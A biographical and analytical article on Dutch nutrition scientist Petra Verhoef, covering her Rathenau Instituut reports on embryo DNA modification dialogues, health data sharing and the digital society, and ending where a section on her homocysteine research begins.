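# Petra Verhoef: career and work at the Rathenau Instituut

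## From nutrition research to the Rathenau Instituut and the Nutrition Centre

Petra Verhoef is a Dutch nutrition scientist and the General Director of the Netherlands Nutrition Centre (Voedingscentrum), which advises consumers and professionals on healthy, sustainable and safe eating. The Dutch ministries of health and agriculture fund the centre. She previously worked at two universities, at the food and consumer goods company Unilever, and at the Rathenau Instituut in The Hague, an independent institute that studies how science and technology affect society and informs parliament and the public.

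The outline of her career comes from a short speaker's biography, Food Matters Live's *Petra Verhoef*. She studied human nutrition at Wageningen University & Research, the Dutch university best known for food and agriculture, and took her doctorate there in nutritional epidemiology, the study of how diet relates to disease in large groups of people. The biography then lists jobs at Wageningen, the Harvard School of Public Health in Boston, Unilever's research and development arm and the Rathenau Instituut, in that order. It describes the promotion of public health and innovation in the food chain as key themes of her career. It gives no dates, so the years of her doctorate and her time at Harvard and Unilever remain unclear. She has also been a municipal councillor in Lansingerland, near Rotterdam.

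### What the Rathenau Instituut does

The Dutch government set up the institute in 1986 as the Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment, to study how technology affects people's lives. According to the Rathenau Instituut's *Who we are*, it was later renamed after Gerhart Rathenau (1911–1989), who helped lay the foundations of Dutch science and technology policy.

Technology assessment is research into the social, ethical and political effects of a technology, done to inform public debate and political decisions. Engineers and doctors usually ask whether a new technique works and is safe. Technology assessors need those answers too, but they also ask other questions. Melanie Peters, director of the Rathenau Instituut from the end of 2015 until her death in August 2021, listed some of them in its *Annual report 2019*, using changes to the DNA of embryos as her example. She asked what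 is currently allowed and what is possible, who benefits and who pays, what is uncertain, and what views of the subject exist in society.

Only some of these questions have factual answers. In a 2019 series on how ministries obtain knowledge, the institute's researchers argued that proving a measure works does not show whether introducing it is desirable. That judgement depends on public values, the things a society wants to protect when it adopts a technology, such as privacy, autonomy, safety, fairness and democratic control. Much of the institute's work is therefore to find out which values people hold and what they do when two of them conflict.

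A 2019 study for the Dutch police, *Citizens and sensors*, is a good example of the method. The police wanted to know what people thought of bodycams, Wi-Fi trackers that map crowds, and similar devices. Most answers depended on the situation, and people accepted sensors more readily the more crowded or unsafe a public place was. They cared about security and privacy, but also about democratic rights, transparency, efficiency and human contact, and they did not want sensors to replace officers on the street. The researchers drew up eight ground rules from these findings, and the Rathenau Instituut reported that the rules were being used at workshops inside and outside the police force. According to the institute's *Annual Report 2020*, the justice minister, Ferdinand Grapperhaus, referred to the study a year later when he answered MPs' questions about discriminatory algorithms and mass surveillance.

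The Rathenau Instituut's main audience is parliament. The institute's staff brief committees, join round-table discussions and write short "Messages to Parliament" on topics about to be debated. In 2020 they sent 21 of these messages, and the institute counted 532 references to its work in official parliamentary documents and 26 debates in which its work came up in the arguments. These counts are a fair measure of the institute's visibility in The Hague, but poor evidence that it changed anyone's mind, since MPs can cite a report to support a position they already held.

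In 2019 the Ministry of Education, Culture and Science supplied €4.519 million of the Rathenau Instituut's €5.270 million income, or 86%. The rest came largely from contract projects, some of them also for ministries. Because the institute advises on government policy while relying on government money, it has several safeguards for its independence. It is administratively part of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, through which the ministry's money passes. Its own board, made up mostly of academics and people with supervisory posts elsewhere, decides the work programme. It takes on outside projects only if it can publish the results, and it aims to keep outside funding at or below 20% of its core grant. According to the institute's *Annual Report 2021*, the figure was 18% that year, when the institute had 58 employees.

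The work programme runs for two years and groups the research into themes. The Rathenau Instituut's *Werkprogramma 2019-2020* has four themes: digital society, making perfect lives, knowledge-driven democracy and vital knowledge ecosystems (the universities, companies and public bodies that produce knowledge together). The institute's *Work programme for 2021-2022* (2021) keeps the first two names and changes the others to "democratic information society" and "robust science and knowledge ecosystems".

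Making Perfect Lives (Maakbare levens) is the theme closest to Verhoef's training. The Rathenau Instituut's *Making perfect lives* describes three topics for new research in 2019 and 2020:

- techniques that intervene in birth, the body and the length of life, from embryo editing to regenerative medicine;
- changes in prevention and care, including health apps and the question of who answers for their effects;
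- health, lifestyle and sustainable food, including how far individuals are responsible for what they eat.

The last of these is a common subject for a nutrition scientist. The description of the theme also includes a warning that "there is a lot of money to be made" from people's longing for perfection. It does not name a coordinator.

### Verhoef's post and her years there

The earliest dated record of Verhoef at the institute is her name on *Health at the centre*, a 170-page report on sharing health data published on 23 January 2019. Neither this report nor the institute's annual reports for 2019, 2020 and 2021 state when she joined. Together, the annual reports list nine reports with her name among the authors. The table gives each report's theme, based on where the institute filed or discussed it.

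| Date | Report (Dutch titles in translation) | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2019 | *Health at the centre* | Making Perfect Lives |
| 9 April 2019 | *Prepared for practice* | Knowledge ecosystems |
| 17 July 2019 | *Essentially different* | Making Perfect Lives |
| 2 October 2019 | *Discussing the modification of heritable DNA in embryos* | Making Perfect Lives |
| 11 March 2020 | *Weight in the scales* | Making Perfect Lives |
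| 3 December 2020 | *Data solidarity for health* | Making Perfect Lives |
| 25 May 2021 | *Valuable use of human DNA data* | Making Perfect Lives |
| 9 July 2021 | *Flying start for dialogues* | Making Perfect Lives |
| 20 September 2021 | *The state of digital Netherlands* | Digital society |

Seven of the nine publications fall under Making Perfect Lives. *Prepared for practice* is the only one from 2019 that does not. She wrote it with Tijs Sikma and Jasper Deuten at the request of the National Institute for Public Health and the Environment, a government body. It analyses 33 examples of new knowledge and innovation to work out how a research organisation can prepare early for the way society will receive its results. *The state of digital Netherlands*, which she wrote with ten others, is an overview of eight areas of society, including health care.

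Verhoef's title is less clear than her subjects. The annual reports for 2019 and 2020 give no title for her, but that means little in itself, because the Rathenau Instituut was sparing with titles in those years. Alexandra Vennekens, for example, appears as a researcher in the 2020 report and as a theme coordinator a year later. Verhoef's title appears once, in the 2021 report, where the institute reprints a remark she made to the farming news site NieuweOogst.nl on 25 September 2021 and calls her "Theme coordinator" without naming the theme.

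The remark appears in the chapter on the digital society, but its subject suggests that she ran a different theme. She was talking about growing organs, tissue and cells in animals for transplantation to humans, and argued that the Netherlands need not allow what other countries allow and should hold a dialogue before it decides. The institute's work on donor animals belonged to Making Perfect Lives. The digital chapter also quotes or mentions two other theme coordinators, Mariëtte van Huijstee and Rinie van Est, and a photograph elsewhere in the report shows another, Linda Kool, in the Senate. With Vennekens, that makes five coordinators for four themes, so coordinators cannot be matched to themes by elimination.

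Her talks on artificial intelligence do not settle the matter either. On 7 February 2020 she gave the opening lecture at a meeting of InEen, an organisation of primary healthcare professionals, on using AI to benefit public health. On 2 December 2021 she taught a class for older people in the north of the Netherlands called "Artificial intelligence: curse or blessing?", which was also about health. The institute's series of articles and public dialogues on AI in healthcare were part of its theme Making Perfect Lives, so a specialist in that theme would have given such lectures routinely.

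Verhoef was a theme coordinator at the Rathenau Instituut in September 2021, and most of her reports belonged to the theme Making Perfect Lives. She therefore probably coordinated that theme, at least in 2021, but there is no dated source for this. There is no good evidence that she coordinated Digital Society.

Much of the work behind these reports was talking to people. In 2020 she and two colleagues, Sophie van Baalen and Jeroen Gouman, led discussions around the country and online for the DNA dialogue, a public conversation about changing the DNA of embryos. The dialogue on donor animals followed in the autumn of 2021, with the science platform NEMO Kennislink and other partners. Many of the final-year pupils who took part in Leeuwarden opposed using animals as donors, because of animal suffering and the environment, but were more open to it if they or their families fell ill. At a pig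 farming fair in Den Bosch, visitors were open to animals as organ donors, while many farmers were reluctant to modify them genetically. Older people in Tilburg saw benefits, mainly for the young. The organisers had picked these groups for their different perspectives, so the results show the range of arguments but not how many Dutch people hold each view.

She also wrote for specialists. In 2021, she and Jaswina Elahi contributed an article on radical life extension to *Het eeuwige leven* ("Eternal Life"), an issue of the Dutch bioethics journal Podium voor Bio-ethiek. According to the editors' summary, science has taken many steps towards fulfilling the old wish to live for ever, while debates about euthanasia and the "completed life" show that opinion about the end of life is becoming more varied.

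She continued to work on food throughout. On 6 May 2019 she spoke in Amsterdam at *It's the Food, my Friend*, an annual series of debates on food and agriculture. That evening's debate was about how to make sustainable choices easier and more attractive. On 23 November 2021 she lectured in Brussels on how Flemish knowledge and innovation policy could help make the food system more sustainable. The lecture was part of a thinkers' programme of the Royal Flemish Academy of Belgium for Science and the Arts.

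### The move to the Nutrition Centre

The last dated records of Verhoef at the institute are the Brussels lecture and the class for older people nine days later. She had left by February 2026, when the Rathenau Instituut's *Our Staff* no longer listed her and named Kool, van Huijstee, van Est and Vennekens among the coordinators. She left at some point in the years between, but none of these sources records the month.

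At the Rathenau Instituut, she collected arguments and offered options to politicians, who made the decisions. Her new employer, the Nutrition Centre, advises the public directly on what to eat, most visibly through its food guide, the Wheel of Five.

Verhoef's predecessor as head of the Nutrition Centre, Gerda Feunekes, had a similar career. According to *Gerda Feunekes*, a profile on the company and staff listings website The Org, she began as a doctoral researcher at Wageningen, spent 18 years at Unilever and led the Nutrition Centre from July 2014 to December 2022. She then returned to Wageningen, and Wageningen University & Research's *Petra Caessens appointed as Director of Operations of the Agrotechnology and Food* (2025) confirms that she was General Director of the Agrotechnology and Food Sciences Group by March 2025. Verhoef's own start date is uncertain, because her Food Matters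 Live biography gives her title but not the year she started, and an interim director may have filled the post after Feunekes left.

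## The public dialogue on changing embryo DNA

The DNA dialogue was a series of 27 meetings held from October 2019 to October 2020. About a thousand people in the Netherlands discussed whether changing an embryo's DNA would ever be acceptable, and if so for what purpose. Verhoef coordinated the project's analysis and reporting, and she is one of the three authors named on its results.

### CRISPR and the Dutch ban

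In 2012 Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna developed CRISPR-Cas, a technique for changing DNA that is simpler and more precise than earlier methods. It reopened the old question of whether to change the DNA of embryos. If a doctor changes an embryo's DNA in the laboratory and then places the embryo in a womb, the child will carry the change in every cell, including the egg or sperm cells, and can pass it on. This is called heritable DNA modification, or germline modification. Parents who carry a serious hereditary disease might one day use it to have a healthy child, and others might want to use it to make a child cleverer.

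In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had changed the DNA of twins to make them less likely to catch HIV. He had broken the law, and scientists and doctors around the world considered his actions unacceptable.

In the Netherlands, the Embryo Act (Embryowet) prohibited starting a pregnancy with egg cells, sperm cells or embryos whose DNA had been deliberately changed. As of 2021 it also prohibited creating embryos for research, so scientists could only test DNA changes on embryos left over from fertility treatment. The government of the time had promised in its coalition agreement to wait for a public dialogue before deciding whether to amend the act.

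Lifting the ban would have left other legal issues unresolved. Lawyers and researchers at the National Institute for Public Health and the Environment (RIVM) pointed out that the Dutch rules on genetically modified organisms exclude human beings but cover human cells outside the body. Parliament would therefore have to decide when an embryo counts as a human being under those rules. European law on clinical trials also forbade starting a pregnancy with a modified embryo.

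Many couples could already use embryo selection instead. Doctors create several embryos through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), test them for the disease and place an unaffected one in the womb.

### Preparing the conversation

Eleven organisations initiated the dialogue in 2018, and the health ministry agreed to fund it at the end of that year. Five of them ran the project: the Rathenau Instituut, the heredity information centre Erfocentrum, the clinical genetics department of the Erasmus MC hospital in Rotterdam, the science journalism platform NEMO Kennislink, and NPV, a Christian patient organisation that campaigns for the protection of life. The geneticists and NPV were likely to disagree about embryo research, which made it harder for either to steer the outcome. The partners also agreed to take no position during the project.

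The annexes to DNA-dialoog (2021), which presents the results, summarise the groundwork. Van Baalen, Gouman and Verhoef reviewed the Dutch discussion so far, read reports by ethics councils in several countries and interviewed 14 representatives of groups with a stake in the subject. Their 2019 report, *Discussing the modification of heritable DNA in embryos*, gives ten lessons for the dialogue. One was that organisers should discuss whether to allow the technique alongside how to allow it, because people's answers to the first question often depend on the second. Another was to let groups such as midwives or patients talk among themselves as well as with outsiders.

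The researchers also wrote four scenarios for the Netherlands in 2039:

- The government promotes embryo modification as a normal way to prevent disease.
- Parents buy it on a free market.
- Doctors use it sparingly, to give all children the best possible start.
- The Netherlands forbids it as a precaution.

NEMO Kennislink turned three of these scenarios into short animations about a couple who want a child, and most meetings opened with at least one of them. The team did not animate the free-market scenario, in order to protect the schedule and the quality of the films. That is a pity, because perfection becomes the norm in that scenario, so it would have tested people's views on enhancement hardest.

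The Dutch partners also agreed on fixed terms, because participants in an earlier British pilot had assumed that synonyms for DNA modification meant different things. The partners asked journalists to use the same terms.

### Who took part

*Resultaten van de DNA-dialoog* ("Results of the DNA dialogue"; Gouman, van Baalen and Verhoef, 2021) lists all 27 meetings. The kick-off drew 142 people to a community centre in Rotterdam. Other meetings were much smaller: 17 midwives, 12 children at a children's hospital, 19 older people of Surinamese descent, and two groups of three people with low literacy.

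Recruitment varied with the audience. For open events, the organisers used radio, newspapers, local listings and their own networks. They also joined existing events, such as a film festival and a fair for expectant parents. To reach people who would not respond to a newspaper article, they worked through trusted contacts in community centres and sometimes kept the press away so that participants could speak freely.

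People often came to the open meetings because of their work, a hereditary disease in the family or curiosity. About 100 embryologists and 210 human geneticists took part at two professional gatherings, and together they made up more than a quarter of all participants.

The pandemic narrowed the range further. The organisers cancelled meetings planned in Flevoland, Drenthe, Friesland and Groningen, so most in-person conversations took place in the more urban west and centre of the country. Some events moved partly online, where viewers could type comments into a chat. A moderator read these out but could rarely ask viewers to explain them.

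At each meeting an observer wrote down as much of what people said as possible. Gouman and van Baalen each read three randomly chosen sets of notes, listed the subjects and grouped them into themes. They tested the themes on two more sets and added a missing theme. Then they divided up the notes, labelled each passage by theme, checked each other's labels and settled disagreements by discussion. This is a sound way to avoid missing any type of argument, but they did not count how many people held each view, so a phrase like "most participants" in the results is the researchers' judgement of the conversations.

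### What people accepted, and on what conditions

According to Gouman and colleagues, most participants had no objection in principle to changing the DNA of embryos. A small group thought that it crossed a fundamental line, whatever the benefits. The majority was not enthusiastic either, and attached conditions:

- Doctors should use the technique only to prevent hereditary disease, never to enhance a child.
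- The disease must be serious enough.
- Safety requirements must be stricter than for existing fertility treatments, because mistakes would be irreversible and later generations could inherit them.
- Parents must be able to make a free and well-informed choice, including the choice to do nothing.

Participants had the most trouble with the second condition. They often brought up autism and hereditary deafness, which some considered serious and others did not. They also noticed that suffering depends partly on how society treats the people affected. One participant said that their low literacy was a handicap mainly because of society, and that society should change.

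Participants saw two ways to limit which conditions could be treated. The first was a fixed list of diseases, which some preferred because they feared that doctors would otherwise treat milder and milder conditions. The second was to judge each case separately, so that a doctor could consider the family's circumstances. Either way, someone has to decide what goes on the list or what counts as serious in a particular family.

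Participants did not agree on research with embryos. At a meeting in Apeldoorn in October 2020, a Catholic and a Protestant ethicist had no objection to repairing DNA as such, but held that human life deserves full protection from fertilisation, which ruled out any method that destroys embryos. Chief Rabbi Raphael Evers argued that an embryo in a laboratory deserves less protection than one in the womb, and accepted research on leftover IVF embryos but not the creation of embryos for research. The Muslim theologian Rashwan Bafati said most Islamic scholars believe that the soul enters the unborn child 120 days after fertilisation, and that the child has full protection only from that point.

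Many worries were about other people's reactions. Participants feared that parents who declined the technique would have to justify themselves, and that people with hereditary diseases would be less accepted or get worse care. They did not want the government to use the technique to save money on health care. Children and teenagers tended to value the differences between people, and wanted their parents to appreciate them as they were.

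Among the professionals, midwives wanted to know how to help parents choose freely, while fertility doctors and scientists focused on safety. They often saw little moral difference between modifying embryos and selecting them, but considered modification much riskier.

The researchers also found a misunderstanding that weakens some of the support. Many participants seemed to think of the technique as a very early treatment for a child who would otherwise be born ill. In practice, a laboratory would modify several embryos, pick one in which the change had worked, and freeze the others, destroy them or use them for research, which makes the technique an advanced form of embryo selection. At a workshop in September 2020, experts on the funding of fertility care said that its main benefit would probably be to "repair" affected embryos, so that couples who already use selection have more embryos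 to choose from. Gouman and colleagues acknowledge that participants who did not know this may have overestimated the benefits.

This is why their first recommendation to policymakers is to find out whether the technique has enough advantages over embryo selection to be worth allowing. They also advised politicians to discuss the technique together with embryo selection and prenatal testing, because all three raise many of the same questions.

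### The surveys

As with the dialogue on donor animals, the meetings show the range of arguments but not what share of the population holds each view, because participants chose to come or the organisers approached them for their background. Gouman and colleagues acknowledged that participants did not all agree and that the team had spoken to nowhere near all Dutch people, which they wrote was not necessary. Their subtitle, which translates as "This is what the Dutch think about modifying embryo DNA", implies that the findings represent the population more fully than they do.

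For numbers, the project had two national surveys by Erasmus MC, using an online panel of the research firm Motivaction. In August 2019, before the first meeting, 1,172 people filled in the questionnaire. A new sample of 1,209 people did so in April 2020. The DNA-dialoog annexes give these results for the second survey:

| Purpose of changing the embryo's DNA | Respondents who agreed |
|---|---|
| To avoid passing on a serious muscle disease | 70.0% |
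| To protect the child against serious infections such as HIV | 38.9% |
| To make the child more intelligent | 7.3% |

The order matches what the researchers heard in the meetings, with clear support for preventing serious disease and very little for enhancement. The 70% measures support for a perfected technique that did not exist. Respondents were told to assume that the technique was safe and worked well, which participants in the meetings doubted. Both samples were also older and more highly educated than the Dutch population, although Motivaction had tried to make them representative.

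The Erasmus researchers also concluded that the Dutch had "reasonable to good" confidence that the government would take the public's interests into account when deciding about embryo DNA. But in their own figures, almost half of respondents had little or no confidence (29.2% had only a little and 16.2% had none).

There is little evidence on whether the dialogue changed people's minds. Only 46 participants filled in the questionnaire both before and after a meeting. Some wrote that they understood other people's views better or found the subject more complicated than they had thought. More people in the second national survey than in the first had seen something about embryo modification in the media in the previous year, but the dialogue was not the only possible cause.

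### Advice for the next dialogue

The partners presented the results on 25 January 2021, and a senior official of the health ministry accepted the report. The Rathenau Instituut did not write one of its usual Messages to Parliament, because the report belonged to all the partners. It could still do so when MPs discussed the Embryo Act.

Later that year the coordinators published advice for future organisers in *Vliegende start voor dialogen* ("Flying start for dialogues"; Verhoef, Pot and colleagues, 2021), which lists Verhoef first and describes her as the coordinator for the Rathenau Instituut. They mainly argue that people need to hear about the dilemmas for society and how others see those dilemmas, as well as facts about benefits and risks. Organisers who rely on facts alone follow what researchers call the information deficit model, which treats disagreement as a lack of knowledge.

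This changes what experts should do. The organisers asked scientists to answer questions, share their own doubts and explore the subject with others without trying to persuade them. That may be difficult, since more than half of the experts in a separate study by Erasmus MC thought their role in public dialogue was mainly to inform.

The advice is most useful where it describes what went wrong. At the kick-off, the organisers asked people to respond to statements, some of them ambiguous, and the conversation turned into a debate for and against. They then replaced the statements with emoji cards. A participant could hold up a sad or thoughtful face, and the moderator would ask what it meant. Groups of three to five, with simpler versions of the animations, worked well for people with low literacy.

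Some of the original lessons were not applied in the actual conversations. The team had planned to distinguish between laboratory research, research on people and use in practice, but moderators hardly ever did so. Verhoef and colleagues thought that this did no harm and made the discussions more natural. It may also have had a drawback, since many participants misunderstood the procedure.

During the project, politicians asked whether the organisers should speak to many more people. The coordinators answered that a dialogue needs different perspectives, not necessarily as many people as possible. This is a good defence of a project that collects arguments, but it does not support their claim that the audience at the kick-off was a representative reflection of Rotterdam, for which they give no figures. The advice is also the organisers' assessment of their own work. They tried several formats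 but did not run a controlled comparison of them.

In their essay on radical life extension, Verhoef and Jaswina Elahi argue in their own names. Readers can judge their reasoning, but the essay cannot show how widely others share it. The dialogue reports, by contrast, record the reasoning of hundreds of other people. Because the partners had agreed to stay neutral, the reports reveal little about what Verhoef herself thought of changing embryo DNA.

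## Reports on health data and the digital society

Between 2018 and 2021 Verhoef co-wrote several Rathenau Instituut reports on health data and one on the digital society as a whole. For these reports, she and her colleagues drew their own conclusions from documents, cases and interviews and used them to advise the government, whereas in the DNA dialogue they recorded what members of the public thought.

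The work on health data began after the Dutch Senate blocked a national electronic health record in 2011, doubting that the system would protect patients' data. The government then tried to give patients more control. Under a new law, everyone would be able to see their medical records online from July 2020 and choose which care providers could share them.

Niezen and Verhoef (2018) examined these plans in *Digitale gezondheidsregie* ("Digital health management"). According to the Rathenau Instituut's English summary, *Responsible digital health management*, developers concentrated on privacy and on chronically ill patients. They paid less attention to other kinds of patients, to the changes doctors would have to make, and to what companies outside health care might do with the data. The report came out in May 2018, so Verhoef was at the institute at least eight months before *Health at the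 centre* appeared.

### Eleven services for sharing health data

Niezen, Edelenbosch and colleagues (2019), in *Health at the centre*, asked how far digital services let people control their health data and so manage their health. Verhoef is the last of the four authors, after Maartje Niezen, Rosanne Edelenbosch and Lisa van Bodegom. They studied eleven services:

| Type of service | What it does | Services studied |
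|---|---|---|
| Online portals | Let patients in mental health and addiction care see their data, message a therapist and do exercises | Karify, Minddistrict, Therapieland |
| Health apps | Track behaviour or symptoms and give feedback | StressCoach, SamenGezond, MS Sherpa |
| Personal health environments | Combine records from different care providers with data that people collect themselves | Philips VitalHealth's MyHealthJourney, Vital10, Patients Know Best |
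| Public platforms | Pool many people's data for comparison and research | PatientsLikeMe, MIDATA |

From October 2017 to October 2018, the researchers read the literature, held 25 interviews and 11 less formal discussions, and tested their interim results at a workshop with 19 professionals. They let respondents correct factual errors in a draft.

Niezen and colleagues spoke to 25 developers or company spokespeople, but only seven patients or patient representatives and two healthcare providers. (They give a total of 40 respondents, but their categories add up to 55, so they may have counted some people twice.) They explain that they wanted to describe the services accurately, and developers are a good source for that. Developers are a weaker source on whether the services help anyone. For the chapter on apps, the team interviewed seven people, all developers, researchers or managers.

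### How the data flow

The researchers describe a "data loop", in which a service collects data about a person, combines them with other data, compares the result with a standard and gives advice. The person may then change their behaviour, which produces new data. If a doctor or therapist also sees the data, they can adjust the treatment, which adds a second loop.

One example is MS Sherpa, an app for people with multiple sclerosis. Patients record their mood and tiredness and do short tests on their phones, such as a two-minute walk. The app combines the results with medical data and readings from an activity tracker. Patients can learn when to rest, and doctors can see whether a medicine is working. The developers also wanted self-learning software to predict the course of the disease, but in 2018 university hospitals were still testing the app.

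SamenGezond, an app from the health insurer Menzis, has a broader aim. It turns questionnaires and sensor readings into a fitness score between 0 and 1,000. An automated coach gives tips, and users earn points to spend in an online shop. The researchers found its scientific basis less clear than that of the other two apps. In all three, users could not see which health standards the advice was based on or how good the analysis was.

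The two public platforms differ mainly in who controls the data. PatientsLikeMe, an American company with about 600,000 members at the time, sold data to drug companies and other partners after removing identifying details. Members received no payment, and once they had shared their data it was almost impossible to regain control. MIDATA is a Swiss cooperative in which each member has one vote. A committee assesses researchers' requests for data, and account holders decide whether to take part in a project. Niezen and colleagues clearly preferred this model, but MIDATA depended on outside funding and needed many more users to survive.

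### Risks and recommendations

The main finding of *Health at the centre* is that people both gain and lose control over their data. Doctors have a duty of confidentiality, but app companies do not. When patients download their medical records, that duty no longer protects the copy, and others can pressure them to share it. The researchers mention officials who had no right to see the medical records of people on benefits but had demanded them anyway.

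The Dutch quality mark for personal health environments, MedMij, guarantees secure data transfer but not the quality of the data or the advice. Doctors worried about their liability if they used data from a patient's app without being able to judge how accurate the data were.

The researchers also feared that large companies would combine health data with other information and build profiles that affect people's insurance, work or mortgages. This could undermine what the health minister, Bruno Bruins, called "data solidarity", the sharing of data for the sake of public health. Dutch health insurance relies on healthy people helping to pay for the sick. If shared data reveal who lives unhealthily, people may become less willing to contribute.

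Most of these warnings concern what could happen, and the report does not measure how often it did. The evidence on benefits is mixed. Niezen and colleagues cite a review which found that online access to one's own data does not automatically change behaviour or improve health. They also cite controlled trials in which coaching by app improved users' physical and mental health. Some of their sources are weaker. For example, they rely on a newspaper article for their statement that there is no scientific basis for walking 10,000 steps a day.

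They recommend eight actions, which include these proposals:

- Make clear who is liable when a doctor uses data from a patient's app.
- Draw up codes of conduct for developers, including those who use AI and those outside health care.
- Protect the copies of medical data that patients hold themselves.
- Introduce independent quality marks for every type of service.
- Set up a fund that encourages people to share data and compensates them if something goes wrong.
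- Protect people's right not to be measured, analysed or coached, and their right to meaningful human contact.

The last proposal comes from the institute's earlier work on robots. It means that people who do not want digital care should still get good care.

The researchers' general advice was to keep data sharing small in scale and limited to what is necessary. The Rathenau Instituut (2019) repeated this in a Message to Parliament that January. The advice is a reasonable precaution, but the study did not compare the harms or health gains of small and large services. MIDATA's money problems also suggest that a careful small service may not last.

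### Data solidarity

The institute's next publications dealt with medical researchers, who also want to use patient records. In *Gegevensuitwisseling in de zorg* (2019) ("Data exchange in health care"), another Message to Parliament, the institute warned that calls to change privacy rules for research were putting patients' rights under pressure. It suggested managing health data more collectively, which is close to the MIDATA model.

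Gerritsen and Verhoef (2020), in *Datasolidariteit voor gezondheid* ("Data solidarity for health"), returned to the subject in December 2020. That month the institute also sent MPs the Rathenau Instituut's *Verbeterpunten voor datasolidariteit met gezondheidsgegevens* (2020), which contains five proposals:

- Bring privacy law and the law on medical treatment into line with each other.
- Clear up misunderstandings about making data anonymous.
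- Solve the problems of international research across borders.
- Protect people's rights better in apps, portals and AI research.
- Improve the way researchers ask for consent or let people object.

The institute warned that if nothing changed, patients' rights would be at risk and researchers might draw trivial conclusions that do nothing for public health or even damage it. So it treated careful data use as a condition for good research as well as a protection for patients.

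### Control and trust in the digital society

*De stand van digitaal Nederland* ("The state of digital Netherlands"; Kool, Hamer and colleagues, 2021) brings together the institute's earlier research on eight areas: democracy, the data economy, digital infrastructure, government, energy, education, medical data and immersive technology such as virtual reality. It contains no new study. Kool, Hamer and colleagues wrote it for the next government and for parliament's new committee on digital affairs.

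The central argument is that the Dutch were losing *zeggenschap*, a say in how digital technology shapes their lives. Schools, hospitals and public bodies depended on a few large technology companies, which could change their prices, terms or services without asking. The example given is the British government's coronavirus app, which Google and Apple temporarily blocked. As this dependence grows, teachers, doctors and public servants have less influence over their own work.

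People also had reasons to distrust the government's own systems. In the childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, and the government failed to correct this for years. Kool and colleagues took this as evidence that people need to be able to understand decisions made with data and algorithms and to get mistakes corrected.

They also argued that the political debate was too narrow, because politicians asked only whether a system was secure, protected privacy and avoided bias. A system can pass all these tests and still damage the relationship between a teacher and a pupil, or a doctor and a patient. Pupils may be afraid to make mistakes, for example, if software records every step they take. This is the most useful idea in the report, but the authors had little evidence of such effects in schools and called for more research.

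### What the 2021 report said about AI

Kool and colleagues wrote that artificial intelligence could make public services cheaper and better, but their main objection was that governments used risky systems before anyone had shown that they worked. They considered it unproven that AI could predict whether a person would do well in a job or commit fraud. One of their examples was SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud. It had not improved fraud detection, and a court found that it violated the right to privacy.

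Another concern was that parliament often had no chance to judge a system. For example, the police introduced the Crime Anticipation System, software for predicting crime, under existing laws, so MPs never examined a bill about it.

The authors wrote that algorithms in health care often confused professionals by giving recommendations they could not understand. They cite no source for this, so it is hard to tell how common the problem was. The report came out more than a year before ChatGPT, and its criticism covers software that predicts, scores or recommends, not today's chatbots and AI agents.

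The authors made three demands of the government:

- Set strong legal requirements for digital technology, with strict supervision.
- Base innovation on public values, and let parliament examine whether a system is necessary and whether it works.
- Give citizens and professionals, such as teachers, doctors and police officers, more say over the technology they use.

The chapter on medical data applies the same ideas to health care. The health ministry had missed its target of giving everyone digital access to their own data by July 2020. Kool and colleagues thought that expectations of apps were too high and that the government was putting too much pressure on people to share their data. They accepted data solidarity only if the purpose of the research was completely clear, the data stayed within health care, the technology was proven and people could refuse.

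### What can be attributed to Verhoef

Verhoef is a named author of these reports and shares responsibility for their conclusions, but her contribution to any particular passage is much harder to identify. In *Health at the centre*, the other three authors developed the codes for analysing the interviews. In *Rathenau Instituut pleit voor het recht om niet gemeten geanalyseerd of beinvloed* (2019), the digital health news site SmartHealth named Niezen as the project leader. According to the Rathenau Instituut's *Every patient has their own story*, Niezen and Edelenbosch did the research on public platforms.

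*De stand van digitaal Nederland* gives even less detail about who did what. It lists the authors alphabetically after Linda Kool and Jurriën Hamer, so Verhoef's place as the last of eleven names does not show how much she contributed. She most likely contributed to the chapter on medical data, which draws on *Health at the centre* and *Datasolidariteit voor gezondheid*, but the report does not confirm this. The recommended citation gives the Rathenau Instituut as the author and lists the researchers in brackets, which is a good reason to treat the report's demands as the institute's position.

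The two reports that she wrote with a single colleague are the best evidence of her interests. The 2018 report is about patients' control over their data, and the 2020 report is about the use of those data for research. The institute published both, and she is listed second on each.

The sources consulted do not document Verhoef's personal views on AI. Her talks on AI and health show only that she knew the subject well enough to teach it. The warnings about AI in the 2021 report are therefore the shared view of its eleven authors and their employer.

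### What has changed since

New European laws have since changed the situation both reports describe. The EU's AI Act, which was only a proposal in 2021, came into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans on certain uses, such as social scoring, have applied since February 2025. Stricter rules for high-risk systems, including many that help decide on benefits or job applications, were due to follow in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

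The act largely meets the first of the three demands, strong legal requirements. It does less for parliamentary control. Before using many high-risk systems, public bodies must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights, but they do not need a vote in parliament. The final act also kept a duty to label deepfakes, which Kool and colleagues had thought would do little to help victims of fake nude images.

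The main change for health data is the European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that came into force in March 2025. It will help patients and doctors use medical records across borders, and it will give researchers access to health data through national bodies. Its main obligations apply from March 2029. People's data will be available for research unless they opt out. The regulation forbids using data obtained through the national bodies for advertising or to raise someone's insurance premium, which addresses one of the fears in *Health at the centre*.

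Dutch organisations are still discussing how much influence citizens should have over this system. *Solidariteit en vertrouwen rond gezondheidsdata* ("Solidarity and trust around health data") (Remmers, Beusink and colleagues, 2025) reports on two working conferences on the question, which included a session on data solidarity. Mijn Data Onze Gezondheid ("My Data Our Health"), one of the organisations behind the report, had earlier set up a Dutch cooperative on the same principles as MIDATA.

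The Rathenau Instituut is also holding citizen dialogues on the wider subject of the digital future from 2025 to 2027. Willemine Willems leads the project, which is not Verhoef's work. In September 2026 Willems told the public administration magazine Binnenlands Bestuur that she had so far found a good deal of unease and resistance (van Trigt, 2026, *Burgerdialogen tonen ongemak over digitale toekomst* ["Citizen dialogues show unease about the digital future"]).

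## Nutrition studies and the 2026 Wheel of Five

Verhoef began her career as an epidemiologist. In the 1990s she studied homocysteine, an amino acid in the blood, as a possible cause of heart disease. The body needs folate and vitamins B6 and B12 to process homocysteine, so people who get too little of these vitamins tend to have more of it in their blood. If homocysteine damages the arteries, a cheap vitamin pill could prevent heart attacks.

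### Homocysteine and heart disease

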